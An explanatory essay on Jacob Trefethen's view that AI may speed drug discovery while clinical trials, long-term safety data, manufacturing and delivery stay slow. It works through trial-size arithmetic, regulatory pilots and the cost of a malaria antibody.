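# Jacob Trefethen on what AI may not speed up in drug development

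## The claim and the path a drug takes to patients

Drug development means finding a substance that might treat or prevent a disease, testing it in the laboratory, in animals and then in people, and getting a regulator's permission to sell it. It usually takes many years, and most candidates fail. Researchers now use artificial intelligence early in this process to predict the shapes of proteins, design new molecules and look for patterns in medical data. Some leaders of AI companies expect much more, up to a cure for every disease. Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research, expects AI to help a lot with discovery but thinks the rest of the process will stay slow unless people change it.

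Trefethen spent years choosing biomedical grants at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2026 he became Head of Life Sciences and Curing Diseases at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company that makes ChatGPT. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that Trefethen had overseen more than $500 million in grants to science and health. Trefethen made his argument about AI in 2025, before taking a job based on the premise that AI can speed up medicine, and he has not dropped it since. In *AI for Alzheimer's* (2026), he wrote that the foundation did not expect to reach its goal of preventing and treating the disease "suddenly".

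The 2025 argument appears in three blog posts and a podcast episode. *What does AI progress mean for medical progress?* makes the general case. The other two posts are about Alzheimer's and have contrasting titles, *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. The podcast is *Hard Drugs*, which Trefethen hosts with the science writer Saloni Dattani. They spend more than four hours on whether AI will cure all disease, taking drug development one stage at a time. Many of the best examples are Dattani's. Trefethen is more sceptical than Dattani about safety and manufacturing, while she is more sceptical about how much AI can learn from existing data.

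In the first post, Trefethen looks 5 to 10 years ahead and rejects two popular positions, that AI is overhyped and that AI will solve everything soon. He assumes that AI will keep improving but still expects medicine to run into bottlenecks, the steps that limit how fast the whole process can go. The bottlenecks he expects to remain are clinical trials, the slow gathering of safety data, manufacturing, delivery to patients, funding for unprofitable work, and public trust. He admits that some of these guesses will be wrong.

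At the end of the episode, both hosts answered no when asked whether all disease would be cured within a decade, Dattani more flatly than Trefethen. Trefethen said he was more optimistic than the average scientist because AI may bring sudden advances in parts of biology, as it already has with proteins. He thinks a lot of progress, though very hard to predict, could follow if companies build AI systems that work and argue together as scientists do. But he thinks the remaining obstacles have more to do with ambition, energy, money and caring than with a shortage of intelligence, so people could start on them now.

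### Two views of AI and medicine

Dattani and Trefethen set out to test a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so", and added that he did not see why not. He hedged both the cure and the date, so he and Trefethen disagree less than a headline would suggest.

Trefethen says such hopes belong to a worldview he often hears from friends in San Francisco. In this view, the physical world is knowable, and science has often had to wait for a few exceptional minds to turn to a problem. Hundreds of thousands of scientists work today, and hundreds of millions of AI agents could soon be doing the same job. People would ask these agents for the smallest set of experiments needed to learn how to prevent illness, and would run them within a few years. A patient could then walk into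 a booth, give blood, a DNA sample and a medical history, and leave with a regimen of seven daily pills for the next year.

The other worldview is probably more common among practising scientists and people who have worked on drugs. They stress how little anyone understands of human biology, and how hard it is to measure the living brain or heart without doing harm. They also point to cost. Computer chips have become steadily cheaper for their power, a trend known as Moore's law, while drug development has become more expensive, which people in the field call Eroom's law (Moore spelled backwards). They see the main problems as lying outside discovery: drugs that turn out to be toxic or act on the wrong part of the body, the expense of trials, the difficulty of making new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to reach the people who need them. Trefethen offers a more cheerful reading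 of the same record, which is that antibiotics, childhood vaccines and statins have already dealt with some of the worst problems, at least in rich countries, and the remaining problems are fiddlier.

His own position takes something from each side. He grants the optimists their premise about AI and keeps the sceptics' list of obstacles.

Sceptics can point to earlier claims of success that proved premature. Dattani quotes a 2025 blog post by the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from the 2000s that gave the impression that one problem after another in protein design had been solved, including protein docking by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Researchers are still working on all of them. Wilke's explanation, as Dattani reports it, is that people apply AI where data is plentiful and success likely, for instance to proteins dissolved in water, and much less to proteins that sit in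 a membrane or change shape as they work. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that AI does best on problems about single molecules, which are the furthest removed from cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's, where no one molecule is to blame and data builds up only as fast as people age. This is a good reason to distrust announcements of success, but a weaker guide to the next ten years, since a field that declared success too early can still succeed later.

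### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Trefethen describes the route with what he calls a toy model, because the details vary with the disease and the drug. Scientists first test a candidate on cells or other biological material in a dish. If it does something useful there, they test it in animals, usually mice, which are sometimes genetically altered to develop a version of the human disease. They often then test it in a second species suited to the illness, such as ferrets for respiratory viruses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually asks for results in two species. Monkeys and other primates tend to reproduce a human disease best, but they are expensive to keep, and laboratories could not get enough of them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

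Animal tests screen drugs poorly, and many drugs that look good in mice do nothing for patients. Suppliers breed laboratory mice to be almost genetically identical, so that any difference between two groups must come from the drug. But this uniformity also makes the results a poor guide to people, who differ from mice and from one another. Trefethen says that most people in biomedicine are very sceptical of most mouse models. He is especially scornful of those for Alzheimer's, because mice live short lives and have very different brains from ours.

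A developer who gets past this stage sends the FDA an application called an Investigational New Drug, a large package of data that asks for permission to test in humans. The developer also improves the manufacturing process, so that the product is reliably what its maker thinks it is. Three phases of human trials follow:

- Phase one usually involves tens of healthy adults, and checks that the drug does not cause serious problems in the human body.
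- Phase two involves perhaps hundreds of people, usually ones who have the disease. Researchers collect more safety data, often compare several doses, and look for the first signs of efficacy, meaning that the drug does what it is meant to do in the people it is meant for.
- Phase three is usually the most expensive. It often takes thousands of people, though the number can be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands, and it generally compares one chosen dose with a placebo or with the treatment that doctors already use.

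If the results hold up, the developer submits thousands of pages to the FDA, which takes 6 to 10 months to approve or reject the drug. After approval, the FDA may require further studies and can withdraw a drug that does badly in them, which Trefethen says happens fairly often. Rarer side effects also appear once hundreds of thousands of people take the drug, but it is harder to tell what the drug caused because these patients were not randomly assigned to it.

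At each of these stages Trefethen asks whether AI can speed the work up or let developers skip it. The difference matters a great deal, and a made-up example, which is not one of Trefethen's, shows why. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to pharmacy, with 4 years of discovery and 8 years of everything else. An AI system that doubles the speed of discovery brings the total down to 10 years. A system that makes discovery ten times faster brings it to 8.4. With instant discovery 8 years are still left, so the whole process is 1.5 times as fast as before, and nothing further that happens in discovery can improve on that. In general, if discovery takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

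1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and this can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Computer scientists know the same rule as Amdahl's law.

The calculation leaves out two effects that favour AI. First, it treats the 8 later years as fixed. Trials of a much better drug need fewer participants, because a large effect is easier to distinguish from chance, and this is Trefethen's biggest hope for efficacy trials. Second, it includes the time one drug takes but not the number of drugs that reach patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one candidate in ten survives human testing and AI raises that to three in ten. The same number of candidates would then give patients three times as many new drugs, even if each still took 8 years. So the claim that AI will bring many more drugs and the claim that it will bring them quickly need separate evidence, and the bottleneck argument applies mostly to the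 second.

### Where Trefethen expects AI to help

Trefethen sounds most hopeful about repurposing, the use of an existing drug against a disease it was not developed for. Dattani gives the example of xanomeline. Researchers tested it against Alzheimer's in the 1990s and found it did little for memory but seemed to reduce hallucinations and delusions, which suggested a use in schizophrenia. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, and its developers shelved it. Other scientists later worked out that it acted on similar receptors in the brain and the gut. They paired it with trospium, which blocks the effect outside the brain, and the FDA approved the combination in 2024.

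When an idea like this comes up, Trefethen wonders why nobody had it earlier, and he thinks AI could find such connections sooner. He says the same of artemisinin, the malaria drug that the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found by going through more than 2,000 traditional recipes, narrowing them to a few hundred and testing dozens. A language model trained on the old texts might well have suggested where to look. Repurposing also appeals to him because many existing drugs are small molecules, simple chemicals that manufacturers can already make very cheaply.

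How far this goes depends on what AI systems can read. Trefethen points out that many useful observations sit in case reports and doctors' notes, behind privacy rules. Dattani worries that many others have never been collected. She describes a cluster of 13 people in an Alpine village who developed ALS, a rare and fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Researchers interviewed the patients and their neighbours about their work, habits and food. All 13 patients had eaten false morels, a kind of wild mushroom, and nobody in the comparison group had. The finding needs confirmation, as Dattani says, because there were so few cases and everyone was relying on memory. But no AI system could have found it in the medical literature before somebody went to the village and asked.

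Existing data can also be wrong. For years, the standard estimate was that a quarter of the world's population had a latent tuberculosis infection, which causes no symptoms but may flare up later. The tests behind that figure can be positive even in people who have been vaccinated or have already cleared the bacteria. Dattani cites newer estimates of 3 to 6 percent. A model trained on the old test results would repeat the error.

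Trefethen also expects drug candidates designed with AI to succeed more often over time, but says that researchers must check this in cells, tissues and animals before anyone can know. More than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000, he wrote in 2026, and almost all failed to work or had unwanted side effects. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* shares his optimism about candidates but doubts that better ones will be enough. Osteoporosis already has good laboratory and animal models, yet the cost of trials still deters investors. AI also needs rich human data to design good drugs, and much of that data has to come from early trials.

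The boldest hope is that computers could replace some experiments altogether. Several groups are building "virtual cells", computer models that predict how a cell will respond to a change inside it. Dattani describes an early one that a Stanford team finished in 2012. The team chose a bacterium with only a few hundred genes, drew on thousands of papers to write a separate module for each process in the cell, and updated the whole model once per simulated second. It could predict growth and division. But an enzyme in a real cell collides with other molecules many thousands of times a second, and a model that moves in one-second steps leaves out those collisions. Newer projects simulate billions of gene edits. Dattani compares them to weather forecasting, which improves as forecasters check their predictions against what happened, and for cells that checking requires more experiments. A model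 of a single cell is also far from a model of an organ, let alone a patient. Trefethen is hopeful that research will rely much less on mice in a few decades, but he leaves open whether computation alone could replace them.

At one point he argues the optimists' side against Dattani. Suppose, he says, that a very capable AI system identifies scientists' inability to measure the brain well enough as the problem, designs a safe ultrasound device to do it, and specifies an experiment with just 12 primates and 17 measurements. Dattani answers that somebody still has to obtain the primates and take the measurements, and that for many diseases there is too little data for an AI system to work out which experiments are needed. Her second objection is stronger. Understanding Alzheimer's would easily justify using 12 primates, so the optimists' case depends on whether reasoning alone can get from today's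 patchy data to such a short list of experiments.

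## Clinical trials, safety data and approval

Even if AI could produce an excellent drug candidate by reasoning alone, as optimists expect, researchers would still have to test it in people. Trefethen divides what human trials teach into efficacy and safety. He hopes AI will make efficacy trials smaller and cheaper, but he struggles to see how it could replace years of safety data.

### Finding volunteers and waiting for results

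Only about 5 percent of Americans have ever joined a clinical trial, according to the last statistic Trefethen had seen. Many people never hear of a trial that would suit them, because they depend on a doctor mentioning it or on noticing a poster. Others would lose a day's pay by taking part. Bioethicists disagree about whether researchers should pay volunteers substantial sums or only cover their travel, but Trefethen says payment clearly affects how many people take part. He once considered volunteering but gave up because the trial clashed with his job.

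AI could help by matching patients to trials. Dattani says people in the US and UK find it hard even to learn which trials are running. But she wonders whether better matching would reach anyone new or just send the 5 percent who already take part to more trials. Time off work and fair payment may matter more than a better website.

Some people decline to join trials for reasons that AI cannot change. At Open Philanthropy, Trefethen's team funded Alzheimer's trials in which researchers wanted to sample the fluid around the brain and spine after two years to see whether the treatment was helping. This required a spinal tap, which is painful and put volunteers off. Some trials switched to a blood test, which gave less useful samples and left less for any AI system to analyse. Blood tests may still ease this problem. Trefethen noted in 2026 that regulators had approved the first one for Alzheimer's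 the year before, and that researchers can add such tests to trials of other diseases.

A trial may still take years even with enough volunteers. Doctors can cure hepatitis C in about three months, but people who inject drugs can catch it again from an unsterile needle, so a vaccine would still be useful. Trefethen describes a vaccine trial that Andrea Cox led among people who inject drugs. Many of them had little contact with doctors and were likely to miss appointments. The trial ran for six years and found that the vaccine probably did not work.

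Researchers spent much of that time waiting for infections. A vaccine trial compares the number of cases in two groups, so it cannot finish until enough people have caught the disease. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for a real effect (the significance level), and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect (the power). As an invented example, suppose 500 people get a vaccine, 500 get a placebo, and 2 percent of unprotected people catch the virus each year. If the vaccine halves the risk, researchers see about 15 infections a year and need roughly 70, which takes almost five years. If the vaccine is perfect, all the infections occur in the placebo group and six are enough, which takes about seven months. A more effective vaccine can therefore shorten a trial greatly, but researchers still have to wait for people in the placebo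 group to catch the virus.

Dattani gives a harder case, the Zika virus, whose outbreaks may be a decade apart. Zika does most of its damage to babies whose mothers catch it in pregnancy, so a conventional trial that counted birth defects would need hundreds of thousands of participants. Researchers could instead count infections, or run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers who are not pregnant or planning to be. A challenge trial might need a few hundred people or fewer. But nobody could ethically run one for rabies or in children, and Trefethen points out that results in adults may not carry over to children, whose immune systems differ. Still, researchers can cut a trial from hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds by changing its design, without using AI.

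### Why a better drug needs a smaller trial

The standard formula for comparing two cure rates shows how far the better drugs that Trefethen hopes for could shrink a trial. If *p*₁ is the cure rate with the old treatment and *p*₂ the rate with the new one, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. A drug that raises the cure rate from 30 to 40 percent needs about 350 people in each group. One that raises it from 30 to 80 percent needs about 12. The difference between the cure rates is squared, so an effect five times as large cuts the number of people by a factor of about 25, and in this example by slightly more.

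Trefethen's real-world example is imatinib (Gleevec), a cancer drug that did so well in phase two that the FDA authorised it before phase three results were available. Dattani adds AZT, an early HIV drug whose phase two trial was stopped ahead of schedule after 19 people in the placebo group and one in the treatment group had died.

But the formula gives the number of patients a trial needs without accounting for time. If a treatment takes five years to show its benefit, a trial of 24 patients must run as long as a trial of 700. Dattani also points out that phase three trials do more than measure the average effect. A drug may fail in some patients or harm a few, and a tiny trial will not show which ones.

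It is also too early to say how often AI will produce another imatinib. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of these drugs got through phase one, well above the usual rate. In phase two, which begins to test efficacy, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the historical average, though very few drugs had got that far. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase two trial of rentosertib, which it had developed with AI for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity while those on placebo lost a little. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and a larger one is needed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with computer assistance, succeeded in phase three the same year. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug designed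 from scratch with AI. These early results suggest that AI has helped more with making safer, more drug-like molecules than with picking the right biological target, and drugs that fail in phase two usually do so because the target was wrong.

### Biomarkers as a shortcut

Researchers can save time by measuring something that changes earlier than the disease does. A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body, such as a blood protein, and it is called a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it in place of the outcome patients care about. Dattani's best example is the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer many years after infection. Researchers could look for warts and early changes in cells instead of waiting for tumours, and later results confirmed the early findings. She says that in Scotland, nobody in the vaccinated group born around the same time as her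 has developed cervical cancer.

Trefethen hopes that AI will find more such signs by combining measurements that nobody would think to put together, such as particular immune proteins and white blood cell counts. Researchers would then have to confirm the pattern in a new group of people and show that changing the marker changes the disease. Dattani objects that a marker may follow a disease closely without causing it, so a drug could improve the marker and do nothing for the patient. For Alzheimer's, for example, doctors can already prescribe drugs that clear amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, but those drugs do not cure the disease.

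An AI system that is very good at spotting correlations would produce a long list of candidate markers, each needing an experiment. The rest of the work is slow for reasons that have little to do with analysis. The biologist Ruxandra Teslo, writing for Asimov Press, describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint in osteoporosis trials. Companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for a result that all their competitors could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. Getting a marker accepted could still bring a large gain. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, in which the FDA nearly always accepted short-term markers for blood cancers but did so only about half the time for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment.

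### Safety data

Trefethen thinks safety will be harder for AI to speed up than efficacy. The worst efficacy result is that a drug does nothing, while a rare side effect can kill. People's tolerance for harm also depends on why they take the drug. Someone who is already very ill may accept serious side effects, but people taking a preventive drug do not have the disease and may never get it, so they will want the drug to be much safer.

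Rare harms are partly a problem of numbers. If a drug harms one person in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* people who take it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

and this reaches 95 percent only when *n* is about 300,000. Dattani gives one in 100,000 as the overall rate of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Those trials were among the largest ever run, with 30,000 or more participants each. If half of 30,000 people got the vaccine, the chance of even one such case was about 14 percent. One case would also prove little, since people get myocarditis for other reasons.

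Adding participants to a trial does not reveal delayed harms any sooner. Following 10,000 people for one year yields as many person-years of data as following 1,000 people for ten, but only the longer study can reveal a harm that begins in year two. Trefethen gives the example of a daily pill to prevent Alzheimer's that causes brain bleeds after two years. Dattani notes that approved Alzheimer's drugs can already cause bleeding in the brain. Trefethen says that a drug strong enough to prevent the disease is also strong enough to do damage. He doubts that he would advise an older relative to take such a pill every day before anyone had taken it for five years.

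Trefethen is much more hopeful about drugs whose side effects appear within days or weeks. A company could quickly test a very effective drug in a small efficacy trial and give it to several thousand more people for a short time to check for harm.

Dattani sees more room for AI, though she agrees that long-term effects are hard to predict. Many dangerous drug combinations arise because one drug blocks the liver enzyme that clears another, so a good computer model of the liver could help predict many of them. AI could also search online posts, which first led researchers to suspect that COVID-19 caused loss of smell. Such reports are only a starting point, since official databases of side effects accept anything that happens after a treatment, and have included a lightning strike and a divorce.

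The history of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, partly supports both of them. Several European countries had approved it by the early 1960s. Clusters of patients then developed a fatal shortage of white blood cells, and many countries withdrew it. The FDA approved it only in 1990, once its makers had a system for testing patients' blood before each refill. Doctors learned of the danger from patients who had taken the drug, as Trefethen would expect. But the remedy was monitoring, which AI could plausibly help make cheaper.

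Trefethen is less sure of this part of his argument than he might sound. After he published his first post, someone he respects highly told him that he was being far too conservative and that safety data would be less of a problem than he thought. He did not name the critic or give their reasons, and he admitted that he was speculating. One possible reason is that doctors could give a drug first to the people with most to gain, such as those who already have the disease or carry a very high genetic risk. Long-term data would build up while those patients benefited. The data would not arrive faster, but fewer people would have to wait for it. Trefethen's doubt is therefore strongest for a daily pill meant for millions of healthy people.

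### What the regulator can speed up

Dattani and Trefethen give little weight to regulatory review itself. This seems right for the final decision, since even an instant answer would save only the 6 to 10 months the FDA takes. The agency affects development time much more through the evidence it requires beforehand. Trefethen says it might be illegal to sell a preventive Alzheimer's drug before the long-term data exist. In the US, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has judged it safe and effective, so an AI system's prediction is not enough. But the law does not set how many years of data are needed, and the agency can approve a drug on shorter-term data and require more studies afterwards.

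In 2026 the FDA began trying to remove some of the waiting. According to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, the agency started with two cancer trials, one run by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen. Normally, hospitals send results to the company, which analyses them and later submits them to the FDA. In the new trials the agency sees signals of safety and efficacy as they come in. The FDA said it had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, which showed that the system could work technically.

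Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, told reporters that 45 percent of the time between a phase one trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, spoke of saving as much as 20 to 40 percent of trial time. If Makary is right and the FDA could remove all the dead time, the path from phase one to application would go about 1.8 times as fast. That would be a large gain, but these are estimates officials gave at a launch, and two trials cannot confirm them. Real-time reporting shortens the gaps between steps and lets reviewers notice danger sooner, but it does not change how fast a tumour shrinks or how long a side effect takes to appear, which can be more than a year.

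The FDA planned to choose participants in August 2026 for a wider pilot, according to *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics had asked for clearer aims and specific measures of success for a proposed pilot of AI in early trials. In September the FDA (2026) opened a separate scheme, the Expedited IND Pilot, for Investigational New Drug applications. Wu (2026) writes in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that it pairs drugmakers with research institutions so that human testing can begin sooner.

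### Could a trial take one year?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a much larger change. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that as AI designs better drugs, trials will become much faster and might take a year.

Teslo wrote her Asimov Press essay as a reply to Amodei, who she says confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes to run. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients at many hospitals, ship temperature-sensitive vials to those hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

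Her test case is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, which makes them an unusually good animal model. About 84 percent of phase three osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are uncommon and depend partly on who happens to fall, so a trial usually follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

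This is good evidence that reliable drugs do not automatically get quick trials, but weaker evidence about the drugs Amodei has in mind, because a drug can succeed in phase three with a modest benefit, and detecting a modest benefit takes a large trial. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures could be tested in far fewer people, though researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

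The COVID-19 vaccine trials, with 30,000 to 40,000 participants each, also finished within a year, without much help from AI. Dattani attributes this speed to eager volunteers, a disease so common that infections accumulated quickly, overlapping phases, regulators who reviewed the data as it arrived, and public money that let companies start phase three before the earlier results were in. Amodei's one-year timeline is therefore realistic for a disease that shows its effects quickly, if governments and companies make the same effort. It is not realistic for Alzheimer's prevention unless researchers find a biomarker they can trust and people accept less safety data.

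The best answer to Teslo comes from a reader who commented on her essay at Asimov Press. The reader says that Teslo has today's drug-design software in mind, while Amodei means a system at least as capable as the best researchers. Such a system could invent faster ways to test drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If it could cure a disease in those models, with 99 percent certainty that the result would carry over to people, trials might take only a couple of years. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even slow trials would not cancel the benefit, because a few years of testing hardly matter if AI brings a cancer cure forward from 2200 to 2040.

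The second point is right, and it limits what the bottleneck argument can show. Trefethen's claim is about the next 5 to 10 years, so a cure that arrives in 2040 is consistent with it. The first point depends on the 99 percent figure, which someone would have to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a simulator is right at least 99 percent of the time, researchers would need to test about 300 of its predictions in people and find no failures. Past trials could supply some of these tests, but only if the simulator had not been trained on their results. The rest would have to come from new trials, at the current pace.

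Regulators may come to trust models for some questions much sooner than for others. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, start with biosimilars, which are near copies of complex medicines already on sale. Laboratory tests can compare a copy with the original so closely that another efficacy trial may add almost nothing. At the other extreme is a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target never tested in people, for which they see no substitute for a real trial. They want the FDA to say which uncertainty each required study is meant to settle, and to accept a validated model instead wherever one can settle it.

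## Manufacturing and delivery, including in low-income countries

After a regulator approves a drug, someone still has to make it in bulk and deliver it to the people who need it. Dattani and Trefethen both expect AI to help less with this than with discovery. The cost depends largely on the type of treatment, or modality. A pill may cost pennies to make, while a treatment built from a patient's own cells stays expensive even if its design is excellent.

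### From pills to organs

Trefethen considers small-molecule manufacturing a solved problem. The active ingredient often costs pennies, and a company that knows the chemical structure has much of what it needs to copy the drug.

Monoclonal antibodies, protein drugs that bind to one chosen target, are harder to manufacture because living cells have to make them. Manufacturers usually use a line of cells that originally came from hamster ovaries. *Developing affordable monoclonal antibodies for LMICs through high performance manufacturing processes* (Pennypacker, Adewunmi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process. Workers grow the cells in a tank for 21 days, feeding them on a schedule and controlling the temperature, acidity and oxygen. They then use an expensive resin to separate the antibody from everything else in the tank, hold it in acid to inactivate viruses, and purify and filter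 it several more times.

RNA can be simpler to make. Trefethen says manufacturers more or less print the RNA for a vaccine and then wrap it in tiny particles. But some newer RNA medicines have to hold a particular shape, and he is not sure anyone can make those at scale. Cell therapies are even harder to make. In CAR-T, a cancer treatment, a laboratory takes a patient's own immune cells, re-engineers them and returns them. Each batch treats one person, so a bigger factory does little to lower the cost per patient. Whole organs are the hardest to provide because each transplant needs a donor and a surgical team.

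Dattani thinks some treatments may become less personalised. Patients who receive someone else's cells usually have to take drugs that suppress their immune system. If scientists could change the molecules on the surface of donated cells so that the patient's immune system did not attack the cells, one batch might serve many patients. Trefethen hopes so too. Working out which molecules to change is a research problem that AI could plausibly help with, though Dattani did not claim that AI would make such treatments possible.

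### High prices and high costs

Trefethen distinguishes a high price from a high cost. A patent lets a company charge a lot for a pill that costs pennies to make, and the price usually falls once competitors can sell copies. A high cost remains even if nobody makes a profit. His example is a treatment like dialysis, where patients come in every couple of weeks and a professional supervises them. The patient, an insurer or the government has to pay for the machine and the salaries.

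One drug can have both problems. Nirsevimab is an antibody that protects babies against RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. Pennypacker and colleagues give its US retail price as $556 for a 50-milligram dose. According to the Gates Foundation's *Innovations for Exceptionally Low-Cost Monoclonal Antibody (mAb) Manufacturing*, a call for research proposals, the cost of making antibodies has stayed at about $50 to $100 per gram, so the antibody in that dose costs between $2.50 and $5. The price also has to cover research, trials, filling and distribution, so cheaper manufacturing would do little to lower it for American parents. For the poorest countries, even the production cost can be too high.

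### A malaria antibody for West Africa

Trefethen thinks children in West Africa should by now be getting an antibody against malaria before each rainy season. He says that after 50 years of improvements, manufacturers still cannot get the cost below $10 per gram, which is too expensive for public budgets. He is right, and current costs are actually five to ten times the Gates Foundation's target of $10.

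How much this adds to the cost of protecting a child depends on the dose. *Subcutaneous Administration of a Monoclonal Antibody to Prevent Malaria* (Kayentao, Ongoiba and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial of the antibody L9LS in children aged 6 to 10 in Mali. Over six months, a dose of 150 milligrams cut cases of malaria illness by 67 percent, and 300 milligrams cut them by 77 percent.

The children most likely to die of malaria are younger than that. In *Safety and efficacy of the monoclonal antibody L9LS for malaria prevention*, Steinhardt, Kwambai and colleagues (2026) gave 75 to 225 milligrams, depending on weight, to children under five in a part of Kenya where malaria spreads all year. One dose cut illness by only 48 percent over six months. They think young children may need more, and researchers are now testing at least 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or at least 0.45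 grams for a 15-kilogram child.

| Antibody in one dose | At $10 per gram | At $50 per gram | At $100 per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 grams | $1.50 | $7.50 | $15 |
| 0.3 grams | $3 | $15 | $30 |
| 0.45 grams | $4.50 | $22.50 | $45 |

These sums cover only the antibody, not filling vials, keeping them cold, transporting them or paying staff to give the injections. Dattani puts total health spending in Nigeria at about $90 per person per year, so at current costs the antibody in a single 0.3-gram dose would use up a sixth to a third of that. An injection would save some money elsewhere, because the standard protection for children where malaria is seasonal is a monthly course of pills, and health workers struggle to reach families that often.

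Pennypacker and colleagues modelled a South African plant that could come close to the target. Making antibodies in conventional batches would cost about $83 per gram. A continuous process, in which fresh nutrients flow into the tank and workers collect antibody every day, would cost $48, $17 or $11, depending on how much the cells produce. Love, Martin and Orella (2026), in *Manufacturability is access*, say that even optimised versions of this process cost more than $30 per gram. They argue that only small, fully automated factories can regularly get below $10 at the volumes poorer countries are likely to need. They would also replace the hamster cells with microbes that grow quickly on cheap food. They work for a company in this field, as do several members of Pennypacker's team. Both estimates come from models of plants that nobody has built, so the real cost could be well above either.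 LifeArc, a British medical charity, and the Gates Foundation are funding seven early projects that try some of these ideas, including antibodies made by fungi.

Dattani compares the problem to DNA sequencing. Reading one person's genome used to cost millions of dollars, and a deliberate push brought that below $1,000. She wonders whether a similar effort could cut the cost of antibodies as well. Trefethen would support one, but he doubts that AI is what is missing. He expects the savings to come from many small improvements that engineers discover while running large, expensive new plants, and thinks this will take years. The Gates Foundation assumes demand of a tonne a year, enough for 3.3 million doses of 0.3 grams. Companies have little reason to build plants for that demand until governments promise to buy the antibodies, which they can hardly do at today's costs.

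AI may be more useful for reducing the amount of antibody needed per dose, which would also lower the cost. Trefethen does not discuss this possibility. If researchers designed an antibody five times as potent as L9LS, 60 milligrams might work as well as 300. At $50 per gram, that dose would cost $3 without any improvement in manufacturing. The Gates Foundation already funds work on more potent antibodies. Protein design is one of AI's strongest uses in biology, so better discovery could relieve a manufacturing bottleneck here. The new antibody would still need its own trials.

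### Moving production to another company

Poorer countries could make more of their own drugs if companies could easily pass on their manufacturing methods. This is mostly easy for small molecules, but Trefethen says that transferring a more complex product may take 18 months, $10 million, and a lot of flights and visits. He mentioned these figures in passing, so they are a rough guide.

The original manufacturer spends much of the time teaching the new one how to get a particular cell line to produce the right protein in the right quantity, and which tempting shortcuts fail. A checklist helps but leaves a lot out. The new manufacturer must then convince a regulator that it can make the same product every time.

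Dattani asks whether a technician could wear a helmet camera and record everything. Trefethen likes the idea and can imagine better AI using the recordings. Companies already transfer some knowledge as software, such as the controls that cool a tank when it gets too warm. Learning from recordings seems a realistic use for AI, but only if companies share them. Dattani points out that much of the know-how is probably a trade secret.

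### Treatments that need skilled people

A drug that requires regular scans or a specialist at the bedside will be costly to deliver even if the drug itself is free. Trefethen estimates that an MRI scan costs $1,000 and a PET scan $5,000.

Dattani describes waking up after a cold with the room spinning, because tiny crystals in her inner ear had come loose. The remedy is a precise sequence of head and body movements that guides the crystals back into place. She found the instructions online, tried them on herself and felt even worse. A nurse at the hospital then did the same movements properly and largely fixed the problem. Dattani already had all the information an AI system could have given her, but she needed someone trained to perform the movements.

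A sophisticated robot might work instead. Dattani thinks that robot hardware is often harder to improve than software. Trefethen has heard AI optimists say the reverse and has no strong view. Drones already carry medicines to rural areas, and robots already work in operating theatres and drug factories. Love and colleagues' plan for antibodies relies on automation to cut labour costs, so robots may help more with manufacturing than with care. Trefethen expects robots to improve the production of many modalities, but only after heavy investment and years of practice.

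Trefethen's main answer is economic growth, because complicated treatments can reach many people only if incomes rise enough for patients to pay or a bigger economy supports a bigger health budget. Many countries would also have to reform health insurance. He sees one cheaper possibility, that AI might find combinations of vitamins, supplements and small molecules safe enough to take without much monitoring.

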